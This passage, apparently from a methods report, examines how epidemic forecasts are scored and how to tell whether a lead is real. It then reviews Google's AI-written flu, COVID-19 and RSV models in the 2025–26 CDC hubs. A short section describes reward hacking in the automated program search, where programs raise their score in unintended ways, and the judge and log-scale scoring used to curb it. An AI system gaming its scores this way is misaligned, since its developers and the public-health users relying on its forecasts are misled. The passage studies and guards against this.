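An analyst can calculate the WIS on the natural scale, using the counts themselves, or first take the logarithm of every quantile and every outcome. That choice reversed some FluSight results in 2022–23. To see how, suppose that models E and F each forecast a single number for each of two places, a large state at the peak of its season and a small state where admissions have just doubled from 20 to 40.

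| | Outcome | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large state, at its peak | 4,000 | 3,800 | 3,400 |
| Small state, in an early rise | 40 | 20 | 36 |
| Mean error, natural scale | | 110 | 302 |
| Mean error, logarithm of count plus one | | 0.36 | 0.13 |

On the natural scale, E wins easily because it was closer in the large state, and missing the doubling in the small state added only 20 admissions to its error. On the logarithmic scale, that miss is the largest error in the table, so F wins.

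The logarithmic scale measures how well a forecaster predicted growth. Suppose a state has 100 admissions and the epidemic grows at a continuous rate of 0.3 a week, reaching 182 after two weeks. A forecaster who assumed a rate of 0.2 predicts 149 and misses by 33. One who assumed 0.4 predicts 223 and misses by 40. Both were wrong about the growth rate by 0.1, but the forecaster who was too high has a larger error on the natural scale. On the logarithmic scale, both have an error of 0.2, which is 0.1 a week over two weeks.

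This interpretation holds only if everyone starts from the right count. In the earlier invented example, the count for 10 January rose from 300 to 345. A live forecaster who started from 300 and predicted the growth rate perfectly would have an error of 0.14 on the logarithmic scale, while a developer who made the same prediction from the corrected file would have none. Switching to the logarithmic scale therefore does not protect a retrospective test from leaked revisions.

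Bosse and colleagues compared the natural and logarithmic scales on forecasts from seven models in the European COVID-19 hub, covering 32 countries between March 2021 and December 2022. On the natural scale, a tenfold increase in the number of predicted cases made the WIS about seven times as large. On the logarithmic scale, scores for forecasts of 10 cases and 100,000 cases differed only by a factor of about two. Predicting continued growth after a peak worsened scores most on the natural scale, while missing a rise from low numbers, as many models did in Germany in July 2021, worsened them far more on the logarithmic scale.

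The models ranked in mostly the same order on both scales for any single forecast, but their order by average score changed noticeably. The hub's ensemble came first on both scales.

Small counts need care on the logarithmic scale. Zero has no logarithm, so analysts usually add one to every count and quantile. Even then, a range of 0 to 40 in a small state has a logarithmic width of 3.7, while a range of 2,000 to 6,000 in a large one has a width of only 1.1. A cautious forecast for a place with low counts can therefore score worse than a vague forecast for a place with high counts. Bosse and colleagues found that this hurt the scores of the European hub's baseline, whose 50% ranges sometimes included zero. Adding a larger number, such as 10, reduces the problem, while adding a very small one, such as 0.001, gives the smallest countries the most influence.

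Bracher and colleagues defend the natural scale because they think forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. Bosse and colleagues reply that officials may care most about the moment when low numbers begin to rise. Both arguments are reasonable, so the example protocol for FluSight reports scores on both scales. The scale can matter even for a single forecast. With the corrected count of 110, forecasts A and B tie on the natural scale, but B scores 9% better on the logarithmic scale.

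### Coverage

Evaluations report coverage alongside the WIS because an overconfident model can still have a good WIS. In 2022–23, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH had the best WIS in FluSight, 0.61 relative to the baseline, but its 95% ranges contained only 78% of the outcomes.

The WIS is lenient here because its penalty grows only in proportion to the size of the miss. Bracher and colleagues found two FluSight models from 2016–17 that had comparatively good interval scores but exceptionally poor logarithmic scores. Their central predictions were accurate, but the models gave almost no probability to outcomes further away.

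Coverage is easy to manipulate, however, so it cannot replace the WIS. A forecaster could achieve exactly 95% coverage with useless forecasts by giving a 95% range of zero to a million admissions in 19 states out of every 20 and an impossible range in the twentieth.

Coverage closer to the stated level does not always mean a better forecast, either. Bracher and colleagues compared two models, KCDE and SARIMA, whose ranges in 2016–17 were about equally wide. KCDE's 80% ranges contained every outcome, while SARIMA's contained 88%, which is closer to the target. But KCDE had the better WIS, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35, because its ranges were better placed. Narrower ranges could have improved KCDE's score further.

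Reports of a season's coverage should break it down by horizon and by week. In 2022–23, the 95% ranges from CDC's ensemble contained 86% of outcomes one week ahead but only 78% four weeks ahead. *EpiFlow* calculates coverage for each date as the share of places whose outcome fell inside the range. This can show whether a forecaster missed a few states every week or missed nearly all of them in the week the epidemic turned. The second pattern is much more dangerous for hospitals.

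Counting misses above and below the range separately also helps. If a 95% range is right, about 2.5% of outcomes should fall above it and 2.5% below. A model with 5% of outcomes above its ranges and none below has the intended 95% coverage, but outcomes exceed its upper limits twice as often as they should. In small states, where weekly counts of 0, 1 or 2 are common, many outcomes fall exactly on the end of a range, so organisers should say in advance whether those count as inside.

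## Deciding whether a lead is real

Suppose an AI-written model finishes a flu season with a mean WIS of 19 and the hub's ensemble finishes with 20. The model's 5% lead rests on 5,408 pairs of scores, from 26 weekly rounds, 52 places and four horizons. Luck could easily produce a lead of this size even with that many pairs, because the scores are far from independent.

### Why 5,408 scores are worth about 100

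Many of the scores depend on the same counts. The three-week-ahead forecast made on 14 January and the two-week-ahead forecast made on 21 January both predict admissions in the week ending 7 February. The 5,408 forecasts in the example cover only 29 weeks, or 1,508 counts. Neighbouring states go through the same wave, so a forecaster who predicts too early a peak is wrong in dozens of states at once. A model that underestimates growth this week will also often do so again next week.

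Even a weak correlation between scores from the same week can greatly reduce the information they provide. Suppose we subtract the model's WIS from the ensemble's for each forecast, so that a positive difference means the model did better, and these differences have a standard deviation of 20. If a week's 208 differences were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 20 ÷ √208, or about 1.4. If the weekly average instead has a standard deviation of 5, the 208 differences carry only as much information as 16 independent ones. An average correlation of only 0.06 between the differences in a week is enough to cause this.

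The table shows how the assumption about dependence changes the standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance moves the season's average.

| Assumption | Standard error of the lead | Lead of 1.0 in standard errors | How often equally good forecasters would differ by at least 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,408 scores are independent | 0.27 | 3.7 | 0.02% of seasons |
| Only the weeks are independent | 0.98 | 1.0 | 31% |
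| Successive weekly differences have a correlation of 0.6 | 1.96 | 0.5 | 61% |

The last row assumes that the correlation falls as the weeks get further apart, to 0.36 after two weeks and 0.22 after three. This multiplies the variance of the average by (1 + 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 4, which doubles the standard error. The 26 weeks are then equivalent to 6.5 independent weeks, and the 5,408 scores to about 104 independent scores. A 95% range for the model's real lead runs from −2.8 to 4.8, or from 14% worse than the ensemble to 24% better. The season's scores are therefore not enough to establish that the model is better or that the two are equally good.

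Adding more detailed forecasts helps less than it seems to. In the German hub of 2024–25, most of the models' differences from a "same as last week" baseline were statistically significant when Schienle included forecasts for separate age groups. But age groups in one country go through the same winter, so the result is convincing only if the test accounts for the dependence between them.

### Tests that compare weeks

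The simplest protection is to average all the differences in a week before testing anything. This leaves 26 numbers in date order.

The usual test for such a series is one that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. As Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, explain, it divides the mean difference by a standard error that allows for dependence over time:

DM = √P × d ÷ σ, where σ² = γ₀ + 2 × (γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

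Here P is the number of weeks, d is the mean weekly difference, γ₀ is the variance of the weekly differences, and γ₁ and γ₂ are their covariances one and two weeks apart. Analysts usually call a result beyond ±1.96 significant at the 5% level.

The Diebold–Mariano test needs no information about how the forecasters work, but it assumes that the average score difference and its pattern of dependence stay the same throughout. That is doubtful for a flu season, when scores are small in November and much larger around the peak. With few weeks of data, the estimate of σ is also often too low, so the test finds too many significant leads.

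Shin and Schor show this with 40 quarters of forecasts of US economic growth, comparing the average professional forecaster with a forecast of no change. The professionals were significantly better under three standard versions of the test, with test statistics of up to 2.79, but not under four versions designed for short series. One of those four allows for dependence over more periods and requires a larger test statistic for significance. For 26 weeks, its formula gives a threshold of 2.78 instead of 1.96. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the versions for short series when the two kinds disagree.

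Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, applied tests designed for short series to eight teams' forecasts of total US deaths between June 2020 and March 2021. The errors became more volatile partway through, so they tested each 20-week half separately. They compared the forecasts with a curve fitted to the last five weekly totals. One week ahead, no team beat the curve, and the curve was often significantly better. At three and four weeks, some teams did significantly better than the curve, mostly in the first half. CDC's ensemble also beat the curve in the second half, but not significantly.

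A *permutation test* relies less on formulas. If the model and the ensemble are equally good, swapping their names should make no difference on average. For each week, the analyst tosses a coin, swaps all 208 pairs of scores if it lands heads, and then recalculates the season's lead. The *p-value* is the share of 10,000 repetitions that produce a lead at least as large as the real one. In the example it would be about 0.3. Swapping each of the 5,408 pairs separately would repeat the mistake in the first row of the table and give a p-value of about 0.0002.

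Swapping by week still assumes that the weeks are independent. An analyst can swap blocks of four weeks instead, but a season has only seven such blocks, the last one incomplete. Seven blocks allow 128 patterns of swaps, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.016. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, a 2020 set of guidelines, gives the Diebold–Mariano and permutation tests as examples of formal comparisons.

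A *block bootstrap* produces a range for the lead. The analyst draws blocks of consecutive weeks at random, with repeats allowed, joins them into an artificial season of 26 weeks and averages the differences. The analyst repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the range. *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) describes this method for monthly disease forecasts, with blocks of three months and checks using blocks of six and twelve months. Blocks that are too short break up the dependence between nearby weeks and make the range too narrow. Resampling also can't create a kind of winter that the data don't contain. If the real season had one early peak, every artificial season is made from pieces of that season.

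Some studies compare ranks instead of scores, which keeps a single huge epidemic from dominating the result. *EpiCastBench* (2026) ranks forecasting models on many stored epidemic datasets. The best were *foundation models*, which developers train in advance on large collections of time series. TimesFM ranked first on long horizons and Chronos-2 on short and medium ones, but the differences among the foundation models were not significant. Ranks also don't show the size of a lead, so a model that wins narrowly most of the time can rank above one that avoids the worst misses.

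### Checking the scores every Wednesday

A hub produces new scores each week, so a team may be tempted to keep testing and announce its lead as soon as the result is significant, which makes a false lead more likely. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated a comparison of 600 forecasts by two equally good forecasters. An ordinary test at the end should wrongly find a winner about 5% of the time. When they also tested after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts and stopped at the first significant result, the error rate was 12%. In some of their simulations, it reached 15%.

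One proposed test works like a series of bets and stays valid however often someone checks the results. Suppose a benchmark gives a 30% chance that a state's flu admissions will rise next week, and the AI system gives 50%. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the claim that the benchmark is at least as good as the AI system. With a moderate stake and the Brier score, the tester multiplies the capital by 1.75 if admissions rise and by 0.5 if they don't. If the real chance of a rise is 40%, the two forecasts are equally good on average, and the expected capital stays at 1 (0.4 × 1.75 + 0.6 × 0.5).

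The tester repeats this each week with the remaining capital. If the benchmark is at least as good, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore stop in any week that the capital reaches 20 and reject the claim at the 5% level.

The test makes no assumptions about how epidemics behave, but it tests the strong claim that the benchmark is at least as good every week. Rejecting that claim shows only that the AI system was better some of the time. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test the average difference instead. Their method draws a range around the running average that stays valid at every point in the series. They used it to compare win probabilities from the website FiveThirtyEight with those from Las Vegas betting odds for 25,165 baseball games. After about 10,000 games, the range showed that the betting odds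 had been better on average.

These methods are less likely to detect a real lead than a single test at the end. Overlapping horizons weaken Henzi and Ziegel's test further, because nobody knows the outcome of one bet before placing the next. Their test is also for yes-or-no events. Choe and Ramdas's main method requires a score with an upper limit, which the WIS lacks, although they offer alternatives for scores without one. With only 26 weeks, a hub would probably do better to publish running scores for information and run one ordinary test on a date fixed in advance.

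*Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for comparing a whole field of entrants. The method keeps a list that contains the best models with a stated level of confidence, and organisers can update the list after every round. The list stays long when the evidence is limited, which is more informative than a table that names one leader.

### When the winner is partly lucky

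None of these tests corrects for choosing the model after the season. The best score among several dozen entrants is partly due to luck, as is the best score among 200 programs in a backtest.

The number of entrants overstates how many independent competitors there were, so an AI system that beats 20 related models has not passed 20 separate tests. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measured the correlation between models' errors in the US COVID-19 hub from July 2020 to December 2022. For case forecasts, the average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three groups, the average within groups was 0.82, and with four groups it was 0.91. They concluded that the hub's dozens of models were really a few families.

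The correlations also help explain why ensembles often beat the best single model by so little. Dudley and Eisenberg note that the COVID-19 ensemble's error in forecasting deaths was 0.66 of the baseline's, while the best model's was 0.67 and the median model's was 0.87. They calculate that an ensemble of 28 unbiased, independent models with errors of 0.95 would have an error of 0.03, but they get this by dividing the typical error by 28. Averaging divides the variance by 28, so it divides the typical error by the square root of 28, which gives 0.18, still far better than the hub achieved. If the models instead had a correlation of 0.60 and were as good as the median one, the ensemble's error would be 0.68, close to the actual 0.66. The match may be partly luck, since the correlations come from case forecasts rather than death forecasts.

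Luck also affects entrants that didn't come first. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 percentage points for entrants' real skill and 10 points for one season's luck, as in the last row of the first table. If both follow bell curves, the expected share of skill in any lead over the average entrant is a fifth (5² ÷ (5² + 10²)). A model that finished 15 points ahead of the average would then have an expected lead of 3 points next season.

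Past results are consistent with real but unstable differences between models. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* lists CDC's top five flu models for two seasons. Three of the five from 2022–23, including CDC's ensemble, made the list again in 2023–24, but MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH went from first on the list to last. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* compared types of model wave by wave and found none that was better overall. Frutos and colleagues note that during the pandemic, ensembles that gave more weight to recently accurate models worked well for deaths, where skill was stable, but less well for cases, where skill varied from week to week.

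A winner that nobody named before the season therefore needs a second test in the next one.

#### Several entries from one team

A team with several entries can exaggerate its skill by advertising whichever one does best. Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026), a page of running flu scores from February, lists 65 forecasters, including CDC's own ensembles and baselines. UVAFluX has four entries, Georgia Tech three and Google two. Teams have good reasons to enter several models, such as comparing a frozen model with an updated one. But if a team enters four models that are only as good as the benchmark and tests each for a lead at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is about 19% if their scores are independent.

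Submitting several entries also makes it easier to gamble. A team could enter one model that tends to forecast large waves and another that tends to forecast small ones, and one of them would look good in most winters. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who tried to "structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning" and deliberately avoided answers close to those of other contestants. They recommend scoring forecasters over several separate periods, because a gamble that succeeds once seldom succeeds every time.

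A team should name its main entry in the protocol and publish the scores of all its other entries. If it wants to claim a win for any of four entries, it should test each at the 1.25% significance level instead of 5%.

### Missing weeks and late starts

Skipping weeks can help or hurt a model's average score, depending on which weeks it misses. Kennedy and colleagues studied how much each model improved flu ensembles in England in the winter of 2024–25. A cubic regression model, which tends to extend exponential growth, did worst around the peak in late December and early January. A random walk, which predicts no change, did well then. Skipping the weeks around Christmas would therefore have improved the cubic model's average, while starting at Christmas would have improved the random walk's.

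A late entrant also has an information advantage, because its developers have seen how the season began and which rivals are doing well. Its forecasts are still prospective, but like any results for part of a season, they are evidence only about the weeks they cover. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that JHUAPL-DMD beat both the FluSight baseline and CMU-TimeSeries, one of the hub's historically strong models, in the first five weeks of 2024–25. Five weeks are too few to show that a model is generally better.

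The usual remedies for missing forecasts are pairwise comparison and a minimum share of submissions. Comparing every model on one common set of forecasts can also exclude models. Delphi averages scores over either each model's own forecasts or a common set, and the common set leaves out a model called PyRenew, which forecasts too few horizons. Organisers should also drop any horizon whose outcome is already public. In the 2023–24 flu season, teams could submit a forecast for a week whose count CDC had already published, and some copied the count. CDC left that horizon out of its ranking.

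### Learning from rivals' forecasts

Teams in a hub can read one another's forecasts. Coroneo and colleagues report that CDC's COVID-19 forecasts in 2020 were due on Monday and usually went online on Wednesday, so every team could study its rivals' forecasts before the next round. When a hub accepts files through public pull requests, a team that submits late on deadline day can also read forecasts that others uploaded that morning.

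A team that moves its forecast towards other teams' forecasts will score close to the ensemble even if its own model has little skill, which narrows the lead of an original model. Copying also weakens the ensemble, which gains most from models that make different mistakes. High correlations between errors do not prove copying. Dudley and Eisenberg attribute them to shared data and methods and to the habit of tuning each model for its own accuracy.

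Hubs could prevent copying on deadline day by collecting hashes first and publishing all the forecasts together. Copying from earlier weeks is harder to stop, but organisers can measure whether an entry adds anything. Dudley and Eisenberg suggest publishing how much each model improves the ensemble, along with a table of how closely the models' errors agree. Paleka and colleagues similarly suggest giving language models the crowd's forecast openly and scoring only their improvement on it.

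### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose a city cancels public events because of a forecast of 900 admissions, and only 600 people end up in hospital. The forecast scores badly because people acted on it, while a rival forecast of 600 looks skilful even though it didn't account for the cancellations. This effect penalises high forecasts, but they can also benefit if news of a coming wave leads doctors to test more patients for flu, which increases the number of laboratory-confirmed admissions.

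For seasonal flu over three weeks, the effect is probably small, because restrictions take time to reduce infections and longer to reduce hospital admissions. The problem was more serious for COVID-19, because governments were changing the rules during the forecast period. Of the eight teams that Coroneo and colleagues compared, three made assumptions about how social distancing would change and five assumed that existing measures would continue, so their scores partly depended on how well they had guessed government policy.

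Analysts can't simply correct the scores, because nobody can observe the admissions that would have occurred without the forecast. Teams can record their assumptions about policy with each forecast, and organisers can separately report the weeks when those assumptions failed. A developer can also keep a test model's forecasts sealed until the outcome is known, which prevents them from influencing anyone but also from helping anyone.

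### How many seasons a 5% lead would take

An unusual season can also favour one model. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* contrasts the 2024–25 flu season with the two before it. Weekly admissions had peaked in December at fewer than 30,000 in the earlier seasons, but in 2024–25 they peaked in February at more than 50,000, and there were two peaks. A model suited to late double peaks would have looked excellent that winter. Recalculating the lead without its best week is a useful check. If the lead disappears, it depended on that week.

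The number of seasons needed to confirm a lead depends on how much the weekly differences vary. For the usual standards, a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the lead if it is real, the formula is:

seasons = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s² ÷ 26) × (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r) ÷ lead²

Here s is the standard deviation of the weekly differences and r is the correlation between successive weeks. With s = 5, r = 0.6 and a lead of 1.0 on an ensemble WIS of 20, the answer is about 30 seasons. The table gives results for other assumptions, rounded to whole seasons.

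| Real lead over the ensemble | s is 25% of the ensemble's WIS, r = 0.6 | s is 25%, r = 0 | s is 10%, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 10% | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The COVID-19 comparison that Bracher and Funk re-examined gives a rough idea of how much the gap between forecasts varies from week to week. The gap between ERA's programs and the ensemble averaged 3.2 points but was 24 in Christmas week. That week alone implies that the weekly gap has a standard deviation of at least 4 points, or 14% of the ensemble's WIS of 29. A team can better estimate the variation in its own test from archived forecasts of earlier seasons.

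The table's figures are probably too low. They assume that the real lead is the same every winter, that the ensemble doesn't improve, and that the analyst knows s and r in advance. If the real lead varied between seasons with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a test that needs 30 seasons would need 38. No team will keep one model unchanged for that long, so if the weekly differences are as variable as in the first column, a live test of one model is unlikely ever to confirm a 5% lead.

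Teams can shorten the wait by scoring forecasts on a logarithmic scale, which should reduce the variation, or by testing on more epidemics. Testing the same system on flu, COVID-19 and RSV, or in both hemispheres, adds waves that are at least partly independent, but the claim is then about the system's average performance across diseases or countries.

The first rule of the example FluSight protocol leaves the developer to state how to calculate the uncertainty. One suitable method is to average the differences for each Wednesday, report the lead with a 95% range from the Diebold–Mariano test for short series, and check it with a block permutation test. The protocol covers only 13 Wednesdays. At r = 0.6, a model would need a real lead of about 39% under the table's noisier assumptions, or about 16% under the quieter ones, for an 80% chance of a significant result. The developer should therefore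 expect a range that includes zero, and plan from the start to repeat the test in later seasons and combine the results.

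## AI-written models in the 2025–26 US respiratory season

On 30 September 2026, CDC published its evaluation of the previous winter's flu forecasts. *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026) announced the same day that Google's entry had come first. Zahra Shamsi helped lead the project, which used an AI system to write forecasting programs and also entered CDC's hubs for COVID-19 and RSV. Google submitted the forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, so the revised data that explained ERA's lead in 2024–25 cannot explain this result. The season is good evidence that AI-written models can compete with the best human-written models. It is weaker evidence that they will keep beating a hub's ensemble, and the evidence is thinner for COVID-19 and RSV than for flu.

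### How Google changed the system

In the 2024–25 study, ERA picked a single program for each stretch of the season. Bracher and Funk note that Google substantially revised the method before competing live and now combines programs into an ensemble. Martinson and colleagues describe the result as a set of "methodologically diverse" models for each disease, whose forecasts they merged into one.

An ensemble avoids some of the risk of choosing a single model based on a few weeks of scores. It also works better when a search produces models of uneven quality, because the developer has to leave out the bad ones but doesn't have to identify the best. In the retrospective COVID-19 comparison, Aygün and colleagues found that nine of their AI-written models did worse than the hub's baseline.

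How much an ensemble gains depends on how differently its members fail. If M programs are equally good and unbiased, and any two of them have errors with a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average, compared with that of one program, is:

√(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ M)

For ten programs with a correlation of 0.6, this gives 0.80, an error 20% smaller than a single program's. With a correlation of 0.9, it gives 0.95, so the other nine programs add almost nothing. Programs from the same search descend from common ancestors, so they could easily be alike. Aygün and colleagues reported similarities above 0.85 between solutions from their searches, on a scale where 1 means identical. Descriptions of programs written for the same task tend to score high on such a scale anyway, so the figure is not proof that the programs made the same mistakes.

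Google also scored the search's programs on logarithms of the counts. According to Martinson and colleagues, this prevents *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score in a way that its developers did not intend. Large states dominate scores on plain counts, so a search could keep a program that doubles its errors in ten small states but improves slightly in one large state.

The other addition is an automated judge that checks whether each program's code implements the intended scientific theory. For example, the developers might ask for a program that tracks how many people can still catch flu, how many have it and how many are immune. After hundreds of rewrites to improve its score, the code might still contain those three groups but take its forecasts from a curve drawn through the last few counts. Such a program could forecast well, but it would no longer help a health official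 understand the epidemic. It would probably also make the same mistakes as the ensemble's other curve-fitting programs.

Martinson and colleagues tested the logarithmic score and the judge retrospectively, using *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see what changes. This was reasonable, because a leak of revised data would help both versions of the system, but neither finding was confirmed in the live season. To confirm them live, Google would have needed to submit parallel entries from versions without the judge or scored on plain counts. Martinson and colleagues credit the judge with keeping programs faithful to a theory, which does not necessarily make them more accurate. An ablation can show that one kind of score-chasing disappeared, but not that the search has no other way to exploit the score.

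### What Google entered, and when

Google joined FluSight when the hub opened its season in November 2025. Google Research (2026) reported in April that it had submitted flu forecasts every week for every state and horizon. Google joined CDC's year-round COVID-19 hub and newly launched RSV hub later, towards the end of 2025.

Google had two flu entries, which Delphi's February page of running scores lists as Google_SAI-FluEns and Google_SAI-FluBoostQR. Anyone comparing the season's claims needs to know which entry each claim refers to, because a team could advertise whichever did better.

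Google seems to have decided early which model to put forward. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026) lists FluEns as the only Google model contributing to CDC's ensemble, so readers could see Google's entry by early January. CDC's *Consolidated Flu Forecasts Incident Hospitalization 2026 05 30* (2026) still shows FluEns on the Alabama chart, in a round after the evaluated period had closed.

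Readers also had a reason to watch this team before the season began. Aygün and colleagues claimed in September 2025, two months before FluSight opened, to beat the COVID-19 hub's ensemble, so Google's entry was not picked out in May just because it topped the table. But the claim was not a preregistered protocol, and a reader in November could not have known which scale, period or comparison Google would later emphasise.

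CDC did not publish any of the season's forecasts on its FluSight page until 12 December, so the dates of the earliest rounds come from the hub's GitHub repository.

### CDC's evaluation of the flu season

CDC received forecasts from 53 models by 34 teams, and 39 qualified for the evaluation. CDC excluded ten models for missing too many forecasts, including one from its own Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics and one from California's health department, so the ranking lacks some serious competitors. Google's FluEns was not among the ten.

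CDC's ensemble finished seventh of the 39, which is in the top fifth but lower than in any of the three seasons from 2021–22 to 2023–24. If Google came first, five other models also beat the ensemble, so beating it was less remarkable last winter than in those seasons. CDC published this result about its own product, so it is unlikely to have tilted the evaluation in its own favor.

Twelve models, including the ensemble, beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. This is much harder than beating it on average. A model with a 95% chance of beating the baseline in each of the 50 states and Washington DC would do so in all 51 only about 7% of the time if the results were independent. Neighbouring states go through the same wave, so the real odds are better, but a model that fails to beat the baseline in even one state is still excluded from the twelve.

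CDC found that forecasts got worse around periods of rapid change. Its ensemble's ranges missed both the late-December rise and the mid-January fall. Hospitals want to know whether an AI-written model does better in those weeks, which a season's average would not show. Researchers can check this in the hub's archive, which holds every range that Google submitted in December and January, state by state. They have to check by state because Google's entry was missing from the national chart when CDC listed its models in February.

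If all 39 models had been equally good, a model named in advance would have had a 2.6% chance of coming first. First place is therefore fairly strong evidence that Google's model was better than the average entrant. It is much weaker evidence that the model was better than the ensemble or the runner-up. A model exactly as good as the ensemble would finish ahead of it about half the time.

Google's relative WIS against the ensemble and its coverage matter more than its rank. CDC reports scores relative to the baseline, so readers have to calculate the comparison with the ensemble themselves. Coverage matters because a model can rank first with prediction intervals that are too narrow, as MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH did in 2022–23.

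The season also limits how far the result generalizes. CDC preliminarily assessed the season as moderate, and admissions peaked early. FluEns has not been tested live in a winter with a late double peak, as the previous winter had.

### Other AI models in the same field

CDC classifies FluSight models as statistical, mechanistic (simulating how a disease spreads), artificial intelligence or machine learning, or ensemble. These categories describe how a model produces its forecasts, not who wrote it. A program written by ERA could fall into any of them, and a machine-learning model may be written entirely by people. The evaluation therefore cannot compare AI-written models with human-written ones as groups. Other teams have probably used AI coding tools too, which would make the two groups even harder to separate.

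A machine-learning model, the University of North Carolina's InfluPaint, had already led FluSight the season before Google entered. Google's result is new because an automated search wrote the programs.

No type of model was consistently best across the ten seasons that Hines and colleagues analysed, which is a reason not to expect any one approach to remain the best.

### COVID-19 and RSV

In April, Google Research reported on its blog that Google had been "at or near the top" of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19 during the weeks it had taken part. It said that RSV had no public leaderboard but that internal analyses showed similarly strong results.

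Three weeks later, a chart in Dorfman and Brenner's (2026) *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* ranked Google first in average accuracy for all three diseases, with each CDC ensemble given a relative WIS of 1. The post also describes Google's forecasts as at or near the top of "public" leaderboards for all three viruses. Either an RSV leaderboard had opened in those three weeks, or the wording was imprecise.

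The paper by Martinson and colleagues, dated 15 May, and the 19 May post both appeared before the flu season was over. CDC was due to receive one more round of evaluated flu forecasts on 20 May, and the outcomes of that round were not due until June. Hospitals were also still correcting recent counts. The missing weeks were quiet, but quiet weeks count for more on the logarithmic scale that Google used for its rankings. CDC's September report is the better source for flu.

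The COVID-19 hub runs all year, so it has no such closing date. Anyone computing an average has to choose when it starts, and the April post used Google's own start date. That is fair to rivals if they are scored on the same weeks, but it leaves out the autumn weeks before Google joined.

The COVID-19 field was also much smaller, with 20 forecasters in February compared with 65 for flu, according to a second page of running scores from Delphi. Two of the 20 are the hub's own ensemble and baseline, and five come from CDC's forecasting centre, so finishing first means beating about a dozen teams.

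Of the three diseases, RSV is the most interesting test of the method. Martinson and colleagues describe it as a "cold start", a forecasting task with little past data. With only a season or two of data, an automated search could easily settle on a program that fits the peculiarities of a single wave. Success would suggest that the system can guard against overfitting or use information from better-documented diseases. But the published evidence for RSV also depends the most on the project's own calculations.

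### Who kept the score

Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, runs the flu and COVID-19 leaderboards that Google cited to support its claim. Google Research disclosed in April that he was a consultant on the project, and its acknowledgements name him among the five people who led the epidemic forecasting work. He also co-wrote the paper by Martinson and colleagues.

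Reich has interests on the other side too. The University of Massachusetts entered its own flu and COVID-19 models, which compete with Google's.

| | Flu | COVID-19 | RSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google joined | November 2025 | Late 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Google's account in April | At or near the top | At or near the top | Strong in internal analyses |
| Google's account in May | Best average | Best average | Best average |
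| Scores from Reich's leaderboards | Yes | Yes | No leaderboard in April |
| Scores from outside the project | CDC's evaluation, Delphi's charts | Delphi's charts | None cited by Google |

A conflict of interest matters less when others can repeat the calculation. The dated forecasts are in public repositories and CDC publishes the counts, so anyone who doubts a leaderboard can download both and recompute the scores. Whoever runs the leaderboard still makes choices, such as the scale, the period, the horizons and the treatment of missing forecasts, and each can change a model's rank.

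Google's system optimised its programs on a logarithmic scale, which the April rankings also used. This gives them an advantage over models trained on plain counts. But CDC had already made the logarithmic scale its main one in its evaluation of 2023–24, so nobody chose it to suit Google, and any team could have trained for it.

The flu results can be used to check the leaderboards. Reich's flu leaderboard had Google at or near the top in April, and Google came first in a full-season evaluation by CDC staff. This agreement is a reason to take the COVID-19 leaderboard seriously too, though a choice that affected only COVID-19 would go undetected.

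Delphi, which has its own model in both hubs and so has no reason to favor Google, offers another check. It publishes charts rather than a ranking. They show each model's eight-week moving average score, on plain counts and per head of population, and the coverage of its 50% and 90% prediction intervals. Readers can use them to see whether a model's standing depends on the logarithmic scale or on one good stretch. The February charts cover only part of the season, and Google's posts do not mention them.

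Bracher and Funk write that Google's model topped the leaderboards for all three diseases. They had sharply criticised the earlier study, but they call the model's live performance "convincing". They cite Martinson and colleagues for the rankings, so they do not independently confirm the COVID-19 and RSV results.

### The live season and the 2024–25 claim

Google beat the ensembles in real time, but this does not establish that ERA's reported 11% lead over the COVID-19 ensemble on stored data was real. Bracher and Funk say the live result is "not at odds" with their finding that leaked revisions explained the earlier lead, because Google had changed the method and the relative performance of forecasting models can change markedly from one season to the next.

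The live result does not validate the 11% figure. It comes from a different system in a different winter, so it is weak evidence of how the earlier programs would have done with the counts available in December 2024. The flu ranking is even less relevant, because the 2024–25 claim was about COVID-19. Google's COVID-19 entry is the closest thing to a live repeat of that study, and its published ranking comes from Reich's leaderboard.

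The earlier study was still useful. Once the leak is accounted for, the retrospective test suggested that ERA's programs were roughly as good as a combination of the hub's models, and Bracher and Funk regard matching the ensemble as impressive in itself. Martinson and colleagues report that their new ensemble "consistently matched or outperformed" the hub ensembles live. The more cautious part of that claim, that it matched them, would have been a fair prediction from the corrected 2024–25 result.

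Luck could also have helped in the live season. If results for the three diseases were independent, a system exactly as good as the hub ensembles would beat all three about one time in eight. The results are not entirely independent, because the same hospitals report all three diseases and the programs share design choices. Three diseases still provide more evidence than one. If each counted as a separate season, confirming a 5% lead under the noisier assumptions would take ten winters instead of 30.

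### How much people decided

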